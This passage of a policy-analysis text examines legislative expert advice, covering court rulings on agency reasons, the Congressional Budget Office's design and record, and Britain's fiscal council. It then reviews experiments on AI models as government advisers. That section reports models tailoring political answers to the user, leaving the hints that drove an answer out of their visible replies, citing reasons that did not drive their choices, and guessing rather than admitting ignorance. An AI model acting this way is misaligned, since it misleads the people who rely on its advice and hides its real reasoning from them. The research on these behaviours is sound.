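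*Ohio v. EPA*, decided the same week, gives agencies a stronger incentive to answer critics. The EPA had designed a plan to cut ozone pollution from 23 states, but separate court orders removed about half of them. The Court voted 5–4 to suspend the plan while the case continued, because the EPA had probably not explained why the same controls would make sense for fewer states. The dissenters doubted that anyone had clearly raised this objection during the comment period. If they were right, agencies now have to answer objections that critics have barely made, and the safest response is to compile a longer record, which may not be more informative.

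Wildermuth (2026) cites both rulings as signs of the Court's scepticism towards agencies. But in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court unanimously sided with a federal board that had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after writing an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court had wanted the review to say more about the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on what such reviews cover. Agencies can now write shorter reviews with less fear of losing in court, but they also have less reason to disclose indirect effects, which opponents could have used to alert legislators.

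The duty to give reasons is now in dispute. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts should decide the legal questions afresh and then review the agency's policy choice only lightly, upholding even an unwise decision if the agency has reasonably explained it. Pierce wants to keep State Farm's demanding version of the duty but thinks the Supreme Court could overrule that case. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. In its last major ruling on arbitrariness before the Act, in 1935, the Court upheld an agency's order because a lawyer could suggest a plausible justification. A return to that standard would let agencies withhold their evidence.

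Pierce also points out that the Act does not apply to the president, and that by one count 137 statutes let the president act directly. President Trump has taken most of the important actions of his second term this way. An administration that wants to avoid giving reasons can therefore have the president sign an order instead of having an agency write a rule. Pierce would require presidents to give reasons too, partly because each new administration now tries to reverse the last one's policies, and courts would slow that cycle by demanding evidence for every reversal.

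## The Congressional Budget Office: a case study of neutral advice

A legislature can try to hire an unbiased expert instead of designing rules for a biased one. This is the easy case in the models, because an expert with b = 0 has no reason to mislead the floor. The hard part is finding such an expert and stopping the majority from replacing them with a friendlier one. The US Congress has tried to do this since 1974 with the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), whose staff of about 270 forecast the federal budget and estimate what bills would cost.

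Before 1974, Congress depended heavily on the president's budget office for such figures. Congress was also fighting President Nixon over his refusal to spend money it had approved. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act restricted that practice and gave Congress its own budget committees and forecasters. *Further opportunities for the Congressional Budget Office to support Congress* (Couchman 2025) argues that CBO still makes Congress much less dependent on the executive branch for information.

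The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint CBO's director after hearing from the two budget committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*. The U.S. president has no say in the choice. The law requires them to ignore party and consider only fitness for the job. The director serves a four-year term and can be reappointed any number of times. Either chamber can remove the director by resolution, but neither has ever done so.

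The Government Accountability Office (GAO), by contrast, audits federal spending for Congress but has a head nominated by the president, who serves for 15 years. In November 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office. Democrats see this as an attempt to avoid oversight, since the head of GAO can sue an administration that illegally withholds money (Rosenberg 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). CBO is better protected from the president than GAO, but a majority in one chamber could dismiss CBO's director at any time.

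### From a bill to a score

A score is an official estimate of what a bill would cost or save, usually over ten years. CBO produces one for nearly every bill a committee approves, while the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimate the effects of tax changes.

The analysts compare the bill with a baseline, which is a forecast of spending and revenue if current law stays the same. Suppose the baseline puts farm payments at $10 billion a year, and a bill would raise the payment per acre by 10 per cent. If analysts expect the higher rate to bring 5 per cent more land into the programme, the yearly cost becomes 10 × 1.1 × 1.05 = $11.55 billion. The score is the difference from the baseline, $1.55 billion a year or $15.5 billion over ten years. A conventional score includes changes in behaviour like this one but assumes that the bill doesn't change the size of the economy.

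Budget rules give the score its force. Congress sets limits on spending and deficits, and a member can object to a bill that exceeds them. In the Senate, waiving many of these limits takes 60 votes. The rules matter most for reconciliation bills, which need only a simple majority in the Senate but must not add to deficits beyond the years the budget plan covers.

However, CBO's estimate is not binding by itself. The 1974 Act lets each chamber's budget committee decide the official estimate, and the committees normally adopt CBO's. In the models' terms, CBO gives advice under an open rule.

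### Why a majority keeps an adviser that can embarrass it

The basic model suggests one reason for a majority party to create a neutral office. A biased expert does better on average when the floor knows the true θ than when it distrusts the expert's reports. The majority party's leaders are in the same position when they need the median member's vote, so they gain from an office that tells everyone the facts. They will often wish it had given a different number, and they are tempted to interfere later, when a particular bill is at stake.

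At a hearing in November 2025, Republicans on the House Budget Committee both challenged CBO and relied on its credibility. They pressed its director, the economist Phillip Swagel, on the case for an independent audit of the agency. The House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025), a summary of the hearing, highlighted his confirmation that their 2025 tax and spending law lowers health insurance premiums. The same statement from the party's own staff would have persuaded few Democrats. Investors who lend to the government have a similar reason to discount a party's own forecasts.

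Leaders also know that they may lose the next election. A party that turned CBO into its own tool would soon hand that tool to its opponents, since control of the House changed five times between 1995 and 2023. This risk protects CBO only if leaders care about what happens once they are in the minority. In 2023, a Republican House and a Democratic Senate shared the choice of director and reappointed Swagel, who had served in George W. Bush's Treasury. The House Budget Committee (2023) reported that Senator Whitehouse, a Democrat, called him "a fair arbiter when scoring bills".

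Even a majority from the president's party may want its own figures. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.0 per cent a year over 11 years. CBO expects about 1.8 per cent after 2026, close to what the Federal Reserve and most outside forecasters expect, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*. After ten years at the White House's rate, the economy would be about 12 per cent larger than at CBO's, and tax revenue would be larger by roughly as much. A majority can still ignore CBO, as House Republicans did when they assumed 2.6 per cent growth in a 2026 budget debate, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

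CBO is harder to reconcile with Gailmard and Patty's model, in which a legislature can attract experts only by giving them discretion over policy, and the experts it attracts have an agenda. CBO's staff have no authority over policy. In the model, expertise is worth little outside government, but universities and research institutes also value budget analysts, and several CBO directors came from them. CBO's 2027 budget request also allows for an average salary of about $168,000.

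Congress could instead have hired one expert for each party and compared their reports. In the Hong Kong experiment, two opposed advisers with a bias of 0.1 left the floor with a loss of 0.009. A neutral adviser does better if its typical error is below 0.095, or $950 million in the farm example. If the opposed advisers have a bias of 0.2, the threshold rises to $1.76 billion. Congress also needs a single estimate to enforce a budget limit, because it could not settle whether a bill exceeds the limit with two rival estimates. The drawback of a neutral office is that nobody has the same standing to correct it when it is wrong.

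### The forecasting record

CBO (2023) compared its economic forecasts since about 1980 with those of successive administrations and an average of about 50 private forecasts. The table shows errors in percentage points. A positive average error means the forecasts were too high on average. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Forecast | CBO | Administration | Private forecasters |
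|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth over two years, average error | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Economic growth over two years, typical error | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Economic growth over five years, average error | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Economic growth over five years, typical error | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Short-term interest rate over five years, average error | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Short-term interest rate over five years, typical error | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

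CBO forecast growth about as well as the private sector and slightly better than the administrations did. The square of the average error is equivalent to a distributional loss. By that measure, optimism explains about a sixth of the administrations' disadvantage over two years and most of it over five, though these shares are approximate because of rounding. Some of the optimism may be honest, because an administration's forecast assumes that Congress will enact the president's proposals.

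Neutrality has helped less in forecasting deficits. CBO (2024) found that its near-term errors were similar to the administration's. All forecasters tend to miss the same recessions and price shocks, and being unbiased does not help an adviser foresee them.

CBO's largest recent forecasting error was for 2023. It had projected a deficit of $1.0 trillion, and the actual deficit was about twice that. The error equalled 3.9 per cent of GDP, compared with an average of 1.1 per cent since 1985. Spending was $0.6 trillion higher than forecast, and weak revenue accounted for most of the rest of the error. CBO (2024) listed bank failures and changes in student loans among the causes.

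Other errors follow from CBO's instructions. It does not try to predict new laws or most changes in administrative policy, so its January 2025 forecast assumed that tariffs would stay as they were on January 17. The new administration then raised them. Customs duties brought in $195 billion that fiscal year instead of the expected $76 billion, according to CBO (2026). The difference accounted for about half of the forecast's revenue error.

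CBO's *Accuracy of Projections* reports that, over the long run, the agency's revenue forecasts have been too high on average, by 1.2 per cent for the coming budget year and 5.6 per cent for the sixth year. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that CBO repeatedly underestimates revenue and so discourages tax cuts. CBO did underestimate revenue by 10 per cent for 2022 and by 6 per cent for 2025. But the size of its errors is a better reason to criticise it, since revenue typically differs from the forecast by 6 per cent in either direction.

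All these figures measure the accuracy of forecasts for the whole budget, which does not prove that CBO's scores of individual bills are accurate. Critics at Open the Books accept that CBO's routine forecasts are generally accurate but say that it has badly misjudged major policies. The 2010 health law is a fair example. CBO expected about 21 million people to buy insurance through the law's new exchanges in 2016, and about half that number did. Most scores are much harder to check, because nobody can observe what the budget would have been without a law, and a bill that fails has no results to compare with its score.

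### The 2017 health bills

In March 2017, House Republicans proposed to replace much of the 2010 health law. CBO estimated that their bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years but leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Republicans had chosen CBO's director, Keith Hall, in 2015. House Republican leaders cancelled a planned vote on the bill that month because they lacked the support to pass it.

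House Republican leaders brought back an amended bill in May 2017, and the House passed it 217–213 before CBO had finished a new score. Three weeks later, CBO estimated that the bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured and save only $119 billion. It then estimated that the main Senate bill would leave 22 million more people uninsured. The Senate rejected that bill, then rejected a much narrower one by one vote.

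The bills satisfied the budget rules by reducing the deficit. CBO's estimates of insurance coverage had no legal force, but they probably hurt the bills most. They gave hesitant Republicans a reason to vote no that did not come from Democrats. How many votes the estimates changed is unknown, since some conservatives opposed the bills for not going far enough, and several governors opposed the Medicaid cuts.

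The estimates of lost coverage were probably too high. Much of the predicted loss came from ending the tax penalty for people without insurance, and in 2018 CBO reduced its estimate of that penalty's effect by about a third. The bills would still have caused a substantial loss of coverage, because they also cut Medicaid deeply.

That July, some House Republicans proposed amendments to eliminate CBO's budget analysis division or cut its funding. Although the Republican majority was angry with CBO, more than 300 members, including many Republicans, voted against each amendment.

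### The 2025 law and the choice of baseline

In 2025 the Senate majority changed the baseline for estimating the cost of tax cuts rather than interfering with CBO itself. Most of the individual tax cuts that Republicans had passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of that year. Under a current-law baseline, extending them would cost about $3.8 trillion over ten years. Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, used the committee's authority over estimates to adopt a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that the tax cuts would continue anyway, so extending them was counted as costing nothing.

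CBO published estimates that the Senate's bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits compared with current law, but reduce them by about $0.5 trillion compared with Graham's baseline. The Senate used the second figure to apply its rules, so Republicans could make the tax cuts permanent in a reconciliation bill without finding savings to pay for them in later years. Democrats objected, and the Senate upheld Graham's approach along party lines. CBO later estimated that the final law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years.

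Republicans had a reasonable argument that the usual baseline is inconsistent. It assumes that large spending programmes, such as food stamps and farm payments, will continue after the laws behind them expire, but that most temporary tax cuts will end. Voters also see little difference between extending a tax rate and leaving it alone.

Switching baselines halfway, however, can leave much of a tax cut's cost out of the official scores. Suppose Congress passes a tax break worth $10 billion a year for one year, scored at $10 billion against a current-law baseline. It then extends the break for nine more years, scored at zero against a current-policy baseline. Taxpayers get $100 billion in tax cuts, but the official scores add up to $10 billion. Republicans did something similar. In 2017 they set the individual tax cuts to expire, which helped keep that law's score within their budget plan's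 $1.5 trillion limit.

The majority did not suppress any information, since members and reporters still had CBO's current-law estimate, but the estimate no longer restricted what the Senate could do. The episode suggests that a neutral adviser's honesty is easier to protect than its authority, because a majority can change the question without interfering with the adviser. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that members of both chambers introduced bills in April 2026 to clarify how current law enters the baseline.

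### Growth, open models and the single number

Supporters of tax cuts complain that conventional scores leave out effects on economic growth. According to libertylensecon's *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, the White House's economists claimed that growth from the 2025 law would bring in $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion, more than half of the revenue that CBO expected the law to lose. CBO does estimate such effects for major bills, but including them can raise a bill's estimated cost. For the House version of the 2025 law, CBO expected slightly faster growth but also higher interest rates on the government's debt. Including both effects raised the estimated ten-year cost from $2.4 trillion to $2.8 trillion.

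Critics also complain that outsiders cannot see how CBO reaches its figures. In January 2026 Representative Cory Mills, a Republican, introduced a resolution to remove Swagel and a bill to rename the agency the "China Budget Office". His office's *Congressman Cory Mills Introduces the "China Budget Act"* (2026) accuses CBO of blocking Republican bills without giving the basis for its decisions. The charge of secrecy is hard to reconcile with how much CBO publishes. Swagel, in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, cites 24 public collections of code and data and online tools that let users change a model's assumptions. After the November hearing, CBO also published written answers to questions from eight representatives (CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026)).

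Critics still have a point about models that use confidential tax or health records, which CBO is not allowed to release. Published code also cannot fully explain analysts' judgments about untried policies. The National Taxpayers Union's *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers* argues that CBO should be more transparent because its scores heavily influence which proposals advance and how members amend them.

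The strongest criticism is that Congress's budget rules ignore the uncertainty in CBO's estimates. In February 2023, CBO forecast growth of 1.9 per cent, with only a two-thirds chance that the true figure would fall between 0.6 and 3.1 per cent. Budget rules use only the single figure. If the limit is $100 billion, a bill scored at $99 billion complies and one scored at $101 billion does not, although the uncertainty about either score is far greater than $2 billion. Sponsors therefore adjust start and expiry dates until the score is within the limit.

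### Britain's fiscal council

Many other countries have a fiscal council, an independent body that checks the government's budget figures. Britain set up its Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, chooses its three leading members, but a committee of Parliament can veto the choice. The OBR writes the official forecast that the government uses, whereas in Washington CBO and the White House publish rival forecasts. The OBR also checks the government's estimates for its tax and spending measures, but unlike CBO it does not score legislators' alternative proposals.

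In September 2022 the new British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The government's borrowing costs jumped, the Bank of England had to buy bonds to calm the market, and the government soon abandoned most of the plan. Investors seem to have treated the missing forecast as bad news, which supports the argument that neutral advice gives a government credibility. But the tax cuts were also large, and pension funds that had to sell bonds quickly made the fall in bond prices worse. A 2024 law requires an OBR assessment of any major tax or spending announcement.

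CBO's history is good evidence that a partisan legislature can keep a neutral adviser for half a century. It cannot show how much better American laws are as a result, because nobody can observe the same Congresses without CBO. It also does not prove that other legislatures could copy the design, because CBO began with a Congress united against a president, and its first director, Alice Rivlin, had eight years to establish its reputation.

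### The position in late 2026

CBO has a budget of about $75 million for fiscal 2026, and Swagel has asked for 2 per cent more for 2027. In autumn 2025 the agency learned that an intruder had accessed some of its emails, and paying for better security has left less money for its other work. It had 274 staff in March 2026 and expected to shrink to about 268 before growing to 285 if Congress approves the request. *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026), published on the website Bureaucracy Times, counted 395 bills waiting for a cost estimate in the autumn, even though CBO was completing more estimates than before.

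CBO still depends on the executive branch for data. The Education Department used to give it income figures for student borrowers. The department now gets some of them directly from the tax authorities, and the law does not let CBO see those figures. Swagel told Congress that this would significantly weaken CBO's analysis of student aid unless members changed the law.

Mills's resolution went to the House Budget Committee, and Swagel remained in office. His second term ends on January 3, 2027, the day the new Congress begins, and Rosenberg reports that Republicans are about to cede control of Congress. A director who wants another term has some reason to please the budget chairmen. Roll Call's *Sources* (2019) reports that Hall hoped to stay in 2019, but the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee chose Swagel. Hall had overseen the health estimates two years earlier, though that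 may not be why he was replaced. Swagel can remain until Congress's leaders appoint a successor. If he leaves before then, his deputy will take over. A deputy also took over in 1987, when CBO went almost two years without a permanent director.

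## Experiments with AI advisers: which assumptions of the theories hold

A government that wants expert advice can now ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Whether rules designed for committees and agencies would suit such an adviser depends on whether five assumptions in the theories hold for it. The table lists each assumption with the rules that rely on it and the results of recent experiments.

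| Assumption | Rules that rely on it | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The principal knows the size and direction of the bias | Closed rules, caps on discretion | Often false on political questions, where the lean can change with the user |
| Advisers make independent errors | Voting panels | False, especially for the most accurate models |
| Reasons take effort, or someone can check them | Court review of agencies | Reasons take almost no effort, but checking them is cheap too |
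| The expert knows the state | Most of the models | Partly true, depending on the subject |
| Experts learn only in return for influence | Closed rules, discretion for officials | Mostly false |

### A bias that changes with the user

Under a closed rule, the floor learns θ by subtracting the committee's known bias from its bill. This method fails if the adviser's bias depends on who is asking.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put American survey questions to six leading models and varied only a sentence in which the asker stated a political identity. When the asker stated none, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 questions that most divide the parties. The share rose to 85 to 93 per cent when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat and fell to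 14 to 43 per cent when the asker identified as a conservative Republican.

The models had less room to move left, which may explain part of the difference. They also seem to have treated an anonymous asker as a Democrat. When asked which answer such an asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time.

AI systems from different companies differ in how they respond to a user's politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position and matched it to each user's views. Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude gave an answer to strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and to almost nobody else, while xAI's Grok accommodated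 only conservatives. An earlier version of Grok had accommodated liberals on abortion too, so a principal would have to measure the bias again after an update.

The political bias a model shows also depends on the form of the question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that models leaned left on a Swiss political questionnaire but voted like centrists on 48 real referendums. Two of the nine models in the referendum test voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which is a bias towards the status quo that a left-right score would not show.

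Flattery can harm the principal even when the adviser's average bias is zero. Suppose the principal's first guess is 0.5 and the adviser's report moves 40 per cent of the way from the truth towards that guess. The adviser reports 0.74 when θ is 0.9, and 0.26 when θ is 0.1. These errors cancel out on average, so a test of average bias would not detect them. But a principal who follows the reports loses 0.013, about as much as from fully delegating to an agency with a bias of 0.115. A legislature unsure of an agency's bias can limit the agency's choices at both ends of the scale, but such limits do little against advice that is pulled towards the middle.

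This example probably overstates the problem for factual advice. In the models θ is a fact, whereas most of these experiments asked for opinions. Timoneda found that five of the six systems gave every kind of user the same position on climate change and Nazism. The problem is greater when a question mixes facts with values, such as "How much aid should farmers get?"

People also misjudge how far an AI's choices differ from their own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026), He, Shorrer and Xia had 300 Americans make nine choices about money and then predict, for a bonus, what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would choose on a user's behalf. The table shows three of the nine problems. The last one shown is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

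| Decision | People's own choice | People's prediction for the AI | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a gamble, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In eight of the nine problems, people correctly predicted the direction in which the AI's choices would differ from theirs, but they expected only 8 to 20 per cent of the actual difference. In the gamble shown here, they expected the AI to be bolder than people, but it was far more cautious. People with more experience of AI did not predict its choices any better. Newer models may behave more as people expect, but each person also tended to predict that the AI would choose as they did, and a better model would not change that tendency.

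Because of such misjudgements, improving an AI can leave its user worse off. Suppose a user notices only half of an AI's bias and would lose 0.083 by deciding alone. If the bias is 0.6, the user sees 0.3, expects to lose 0.09 by delegating, and decides alone. If the developer cuts the bias to 0.5, the user sees 0.25, expects to lose 0.063, and delegates. The user's actual loss is 0.25, three times the loss from deciding alone.

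### Many models, few independent opinions

A principal may not be able to correct one model's mistakes by asking several, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

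Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers to a question. On one set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three older models forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known.

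The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for correlated advisers.

| Study and panel | Advisers | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models, each prompted in two ways | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli, mixed panel | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Spiro, forecasters | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

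At a correlation of 0.56, no number of models could be worth more than 1.8 independent advisers. Spiro contrasts the forecasting figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but it should be read with care, because hard questions raise the correlation even between people who never share a source. Two forecasters who both say 50 per cent, for example, will always miss by the same amount.

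Voting therefore adds little. Kohli's panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. If the members' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but to match that figure a principal would have had to know which model to believe on each question.

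Agreement among all the advisers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine models were right on 91 per cent of the 319 items where they all agreed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more often than the average correlation between pairs of models would predict. The formula can therefore understate the risk that every adviser is wrong at once.

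Using models from different companies does not solve the problem. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found in a small experiment that adding a second model helped most when one model was reluctant to reach a verdict and the other was decisive. Whether they came from different developers made no difference. Hossain and colleagues added five weak models to a panel of six strong ones, which made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent advisers instead of 1.9. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, below the 93.3 per cent that GPT, Claude and Grok reached as a panel of three.

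The task of every model in these experiments was to give the right answer, so the results apply more directly to advisory panels than to committees with opposed members. Opposed members help the floor by exposing each other's exaggerations, but they cannot expose a mistake they both make.

### Reasons that take no effort to write

An agency's reasons for a rule can inform a court because they took effort to produce or because opponents can check them. But a language model can write a long explanation in seconds. A separate question is whether the explanation names what drove the model's answer. To test this, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key.

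The models followed the hint to a wrong answer 10,506 times. These models write out private reasoning before they answer, and the hint appeared in that reasoning in 88 per cent of the cases, but in the answer a user would see in only 33 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times and never mentioned one in its answer. The count relies on keywords and could miss paraphrases, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

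A model can also explain its choice by citing a factor that had little influence on it. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez 2026), four models decided whether to open a safety report before putting a system into use. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and opening the report could use up as many as 60. The models nearly always justified their choice by weighing expected gains and losses. If every problem led to a failure, that calculation would favour giving up 60 points to open the report when the chance of a problem was 70 per cent, and skipping the report when it was 10 per cent. But raising the stated chance from 10 to 70 per cent made three models only 13 to 21 percentage points more likely to open the report. The fourth opened it almost every time.

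Such explanations still contain information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how well an observer could predict a model's behaviour in similar cases. For the best models, seeing the model's explanation corrected about a third of the observer's wrong predictions.

When AI makes explanations easy to write, an agency's effort no longer signals that a rule is needed. In the earlier example of court review, an unneeded rule was worth only 2 to the agency, so the agency would spend 5 units of effort on an explanation only if the rule was needed. If AI cuts the effort to 0.1, the agency gains from explaining both kinds of rule, and a judge cannot tell from the length or polish of the record whether a rule is needed.

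Deterrence then depends entirely on checking. When an explanation took 1 unit of effort, opponents deterred unneeded rules by exposing more than half of the false claims. If it takes 0.1 units, they have to expose more than 95 per cent. If the agency also loses a further 10 units when it is exposed, a detection rate of 16 per cent is enough. The penalty has to fall on the officials who submit the explanation, because the model that wrote it has no budget or reputation to lose in the way an agency does. Detection may also improve, since opponents can use AI to look for flaws too.

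### Advisers that may not know the answer

In most of the theoretical models, the expert knows θ exactly, and the only problem is whether the expert reports it honestly. Even the best AI model in the Colombian law test, however, was wrong on nearly one question in ten. When AI models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so the errors looked like shared misconceptions rather than random slips.

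An adviser who admits ignorance is much more useful than one who guesses. Suppose an unbiased adviser knows θ 90 per cent of the time. If it admits when it does not know, the principal chooses 0.5 in those cases and loses 0.008 on average. If it instead names a random number and the principal cannot tell which reports are guesses, the average loss is 0.016, even when the principal discounts every report in the best way. Training may encourage guessing. Timoneda cites Kalai and colleagues, who argue that models learn to guess because tests reward a confident guess more than admitting uncertainty.

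Forecasts are harder still, because nobody knows the outcome in advance. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A principal who averaged their forecasts would still have overestimated it, because all three tended to err in the same direction. The models' average squared error was 0.16 to 0.18, about twice the 0.08 of the forecasting website's human community. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may forecast better.

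The answer key can also be wrong. Kohli counted a model's answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models differed from the majority on 51 of the 1,000 items, and the majority may have been wrong on some of those. Random mistakes in a key do little harm. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10 per cent of the correct answers at random, their estimate of the correlation hardly changed. A mistake that most human experts share is more serious, because a principal who scores an AI against those experts would mark it down on the questions where its advice could teach the experts something.

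### What remains of the closed rule

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the floor gives a committee influence partly to make it do research. The four AI models in Tafveez's experiment also did less research when they were charged for it. They looked at the evidence every time when it was free. When they were charged 60 points, Claude Opus 4.8 looked in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 33, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32 and o3 in 18. These rates may be lower than in ordinary use, because the scenarios included some in which models had often skipped the evidence before.

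In that experiment, the cost of research was set by a line in the instructions. A committee decides for itself whether a month of hearings is worth the effort, but whoever writes an AI's instructions can tell it that research is free and pay for the computing with money. The adviser's cost of learning θ, k, is then close to zero, and the principal does not need to offer it influence in exchange for research. This applies only to facts that someone has already recorded. If nobody has surveyed this year's crop, somebody still has to do so before a model can look up the result.

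When k is near zero, the adviser learns θ under either rule, so a closed rule can help only by letting the principal infer more from each proposal. At a bias of 0.05 that gain is 0.013, compared with 0.080 when the committee would do the research only under a closed rule.

Gilligan and Krehbiel's closed rule also helps over a smaller range of biases when research is free. The upper limit falls from about 0.201 to about 0.157, because above 0.157 the rule's only advantage was making the committee learn. Krishna and Morgan's work suggests that a closed rule could help above that limit if the two sides settled on a more complicated pattern of proposals.

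The principal must also know that the bias is small. Suppose an AI has a bias of 0.3 and its user notices a fifth of it, the largest share that people noticed in the delegation experiment. The user then believes the bias is 0.06 and expects to lose 0.004 by accepting every proposal unchanged. The true loss is 0.09, more than the 0.083 from taking no advice. It looks safer to keep the power to amend and put the effort into a less biased model.

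### Tests that no committee would sit through

In one respect, AI advisers suit the theories better than human advisers do, because a principal can measure things about an AI that the theories only assume. A principal can ask an AI the same question 30 times, changing one word, without it remembering the earlier attempts, which is impossible with a committee.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this with AI models in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Google's Gemma misdescribed a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. The error appeared only once in 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the misleading names had caused it. A full investigation of this kind costs $1 to $2. Tools for examining a model's internal activity did not help predict such results, so for now rerunning the question with a change is the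 better way to check a stated reason.

A principal can also test an AI on cases with known answers. If the AI's typical error is 0.1, then 100 past cases are enough to estimate its average bias to within about 0.02. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that several models share before relying on the models' votes.

One weakness of testing on past cases is that the model's training data may include the answers. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the forecasting questions for this reason. The test must also resemble ordinary use. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person asking a typical survey question, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. A bias measured with such questions may differ from the bias in the advice a minister's office receives.

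Finally, a principal can change an AI's instructions. The principal could tell one copy to argue for more farm aid and another to argue for less, creating a committee whose members have opposing biases in known directions. Both copies would still make the same mistakes about the facts.

Instructions also have limited effect on what models choose. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave models 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt a food factory when contamination was legal but rising. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the more cautious or ethical option every time. When Park added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, GPT-5-mini reversed its usual choice in 15 of 60 tests and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one of 60.

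The developer's final training seems to be responsible. A small model from Meta reversed its choice in 20 of 30 tests before this training and in 5 of 57 after it. The share of its answers that ranked shareholders' interests first fell from 69 per cent to 28 per cent, while the share that put customers first rose from 8 per cent to 42 per cent.

A government that buys such a model therefore accepts priorities that a company chose, much as a chamber accepts a committee whose members it did not pick. But a bias that stays the same under pressure is close to the constant b in the theories. A principal can measure it and allow for it, which is much harder when an adviser's answers change to suit the user.

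## Governments using AI advice: practice and proposals

Governments already use AI models to draft laws, pick regulations to repeal and sort public comments. In the best-documented cases, officials may change what the model produces, as legislators may amend a committee's bill under an open rule. That power protects them only if they know that a model wrote the text and have the time and knowledge to check it.

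### Drafting laws in Kingsland and in Congress

Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia (population about 20,000), has used ChatGPT to write laws for the city. The reporter Steven Hsieh obtained Spell's chat history for Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). The history covers 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

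In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT another county's draft rules for data centres and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. The council later passed the ordinance unanimously. Wilkins (2026) recounts in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* that one member praised the work while admitting to not knowing who had done it. An anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed.

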